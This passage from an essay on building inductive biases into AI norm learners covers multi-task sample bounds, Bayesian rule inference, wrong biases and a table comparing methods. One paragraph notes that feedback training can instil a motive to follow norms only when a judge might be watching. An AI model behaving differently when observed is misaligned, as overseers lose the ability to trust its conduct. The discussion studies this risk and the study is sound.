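If norms have something in common, a learner can discover it from some of them and use it for the rest. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, worked out how much this can save. His learner faces a set of related tasks and looks for features that are useful for all of them. With n tasks, the number of samples it needs for each is at most proportional to

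a + b/n,

where a is the number it would need if it already knew the right features, and b measures how many sets of features it has to choose from. For features with yes/no values, Baxter also proves a lower bound of the same form, so no method can do substantially better in general.

For example, let a be 244, the bound for a norm with at most three conditions, and b be 10,000. The table leaves out constants.

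| Norms learned together | Samples per norm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,244 | 10,244 |
| 10 | 1,244 | 12,440 |
| 100 | 344 | 34,400 |
| 1,000 | 254 | 254,000 |

Learning 100 norms separately would take more than a million samples, while learning them together takes 34,400, close to the number of comparison prompts in the InstructGPT data. Adding more norms lowers the average number of samples per norm only a little further, because each norm needs its own 244 samples however good the features are.

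The learner also has to practise on enough tasks for the features to work on new ones, and Baxter's bound on the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to b. Ten judgements about each of a hundred norms are much more useful for this than a thousand judgements about keeping confidences, because features learned from a single norm may suit only that norm. Baxter mentions an experiment in which a learner worked out from 400 Japanese characters how to measure the similarity of two characters, then used this measure to learn 2,600 new ones.

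Baxter's result is consistent with the finding by Ebtekar and colleagues that a learner with no initial bias can't acquire one from data. Baxter's learner starts with a collection of hypothesis spaces, and it fails if none of them suits the tasks.

Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths transferred a prior from a Bayesian model to a neural network. They wrote down a prior over artificial languages, drew many languages from it, and trained the network to learn each one from a few examples. The network could then learn new patterns from little data, as the Bayesian model could. It could also learn from millions of words of ordinary English, which would be impractical for the Bayesian model.

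A designer could do the same for norms by generating thousands of random conjunctions with at most three conditions and training a network to learn each from a few cases. The network would acquire a bias toward short conjunctions without a programmer building it into the weights. It would probably perform poorly on norms unlike those it was trained on.

### A language for rules

A designer can also specify what form a rule may take and let the learner use probability theory to infer which rules people follow. Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan did this in a simulated world in 2024. A newcomer assumed that most members of a group followed the same norms, and inferred the group's obligations and prohibitions from the members' behavior.

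The confidentiality norm shows roughly how many observations such a learner needs. Suppose Maria repeats half of what she hears when no norm forbids it, and breaks a norm 2 per cent of the time. Each time she could betray a confidence and doesn't, the odds that she follows this norm rather than none roughly double (0.98/0.5). If the learner initially treats "no norm" as 9,921 times as probable as this norm, the norm becomes the more probable of the two after 14 such occasions. If one observation in eight is of this kind, that takes about 110 observations.

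If Maria is quiet and repeats only 10 per cent of what she hears, her silence is much weaker evidence of the norm. The learner then needs 109 occasions, or about 870 observations. It also has to know how talkative she would be without the norm, which her behaviour alone may not reveal.

Disclosures are more informative. If the talkative Maria mentions, with a friend's agreement, that the friend is engaged, this one act is 25 to 1 evidence against the rule "never pass on a confidence", since she would do it half the time if the rule didn't exist and only 2 per cent of the time if it did. A learner that observes people can therefore learn a norm's exceptions efficiently, but is slow to learn that the norm exists.

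The designer has to supply the vocabulary, much as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues supplied six relationships. Alcaraz notes that people often have to write such norms by hand, and that listing the circumstances that suspend or reinstate a norm may be even harder. For instance, Anna's agreement suspends the duty of confidence, but the duty returns if somebody forced her to agree. Alcaraz therefore proposes an algorithm that looks for such circumstances in data.

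### When the bias is wrong

A learner that allows only two conditions can't learn the three-condition confidentiality norm, however many samples it gets. At best it learns two of the conditions, and which one it drops depends on which mistakes are rarest in the training data.

Suppose half of all cases involve confidences, the speaker has agreed to disclosure in half, and somebody is in danger in one per cent. The learner will drop the condition about danger, because that makes it wrong in only 0.25 per cent of cases. A developer would probably be satisfied with 99.75 per cent accuracy, even though this learner will keep quiet whenever somebody confides a plan to burn down a shop and doesn't agree to disclosure.

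A preference for two conditions is much less harmful than a strict limit. Suppose the designer gives the true norm a prior probability 1,000 times too low. By the earlier bound for learners with a prior, the learner then needs about 140 extra samples at an error limit of 5 per cent, and about 2,800 at 0.25 per cent, the limit required to detect the exception for danger. Designers who aren't sure that a restriction is right can therefore express it as a preference, because more samples can then correct a mistake.

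A badly chosen bias can also be worse than none. In a control experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave some learners similarities based only on the length of each act's description. The table shows the average number of bad choices in 1,000 rounds when the learners had to find moral acts and when they had to find acts with long descriptions.

| Source of the learner's similarities | Looking for moral acts | Looking for long descriptions |
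|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 38 | 72 |
| Length of the description | 594 | 31 |

The human-like learner was only slightly worse at finding long descriptions. In the simulations, learners with badly corrupted similarities did worse than a standard method that learned about each act separately.

### Do trainers have to know the learner's bias?

Parents teach children norms without looking inside their brains. Some AI alignment researchers think parents succeed because they understand how children generalise. A father who gives his daughter sweets for keeping her brother's secrets can guess that she may stop keeping them when he stops giving her sweets, so he tries something else. On this view, AI developers need a similar understanding of how training shapes a network.

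One reply is that parents don't understand children nearly so well. Children imitate adults who aren't trying to teach them anything, and many grow up with values much like their parents' without anyone planning it. Parents and children share genes and surroundings, which may explain most of this similarity, whether or not anybody understands how. A developer can't count on this with a network, because what it gets from people is mainly text.

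Another reply is that motives matter as well as biases. A girl whose parents disapprove of gossip and whose friends love it can learn both sets of norms perfectly. If she wants her friends' approval more, she will gossip and hide it from her parents. Psychopaths can also learn to imitate the norms of people around them without caring about those norms. On this argument, a system that wants to follow people's norms will find some way to learn them, so the difficult part is giving it that motive.

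For a system trained on feedback, the two problems overlap. "Keep confidences" and "keep confidences when a judge might be watching" are different motives, but also rules that fit the same judgements. The learner's bias partly determines which one training produces. Developers also choose the rewards, so understanding that bias includes predicting which motives a given reward will create.

Current practice relies more on measurement than on theory. Kutasov and colleagues tried many kinds of training data and were surprised by several of the results. OpenAI's researchers say they have no good explanation for why documents about misbehaving AIs sometimes improved their model's behaviour. Developers can choose a good bias by testing, without understanding why it works, if the tests resemble the situations where people will use the model. For situations they can't test, they would need a theory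 of how the model generalises.

### The biases compared

The table lists the methods for adding a bias. Their savings come from very different experiments and calculations, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| What the designer supplies | What it counts against | Saving | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles | Every rule except the stated one | Possibly all judgements about that norm | Vague words, conflicts and loopholes |
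| Documents that explain the principles | Other explanations of the same examples | 10 to 60 times fewer example conversations | The advantage can disappear when examples are plentiful |
| Examples that give good reasons | Rules that fit only the training scenarios | 28 times less text than examples like the tests | Needs a model that can already apply the principles |
| Texts about well-behaved AIs | The expectation that AIs misbehave | Bad choices fell from 45% to 9%, but nobody has counted the judgements saved | The effect faded in realistic tests |
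| Human-like similarities | Rules that treat similar cases differently | Fewer bad choices on new acts, with no count of judgements saved | Poor similarities can be worse than none |
| Practice on many related norms | Features that few norms use | From about a + b samples per norm to a + b/n | The new norm may be unlike the old ones |
| A language of short rules | Long or irregular rules | From 14.5 million samples to 244 in the confidentiality example | No amount of data can teach a norm the language can't express |
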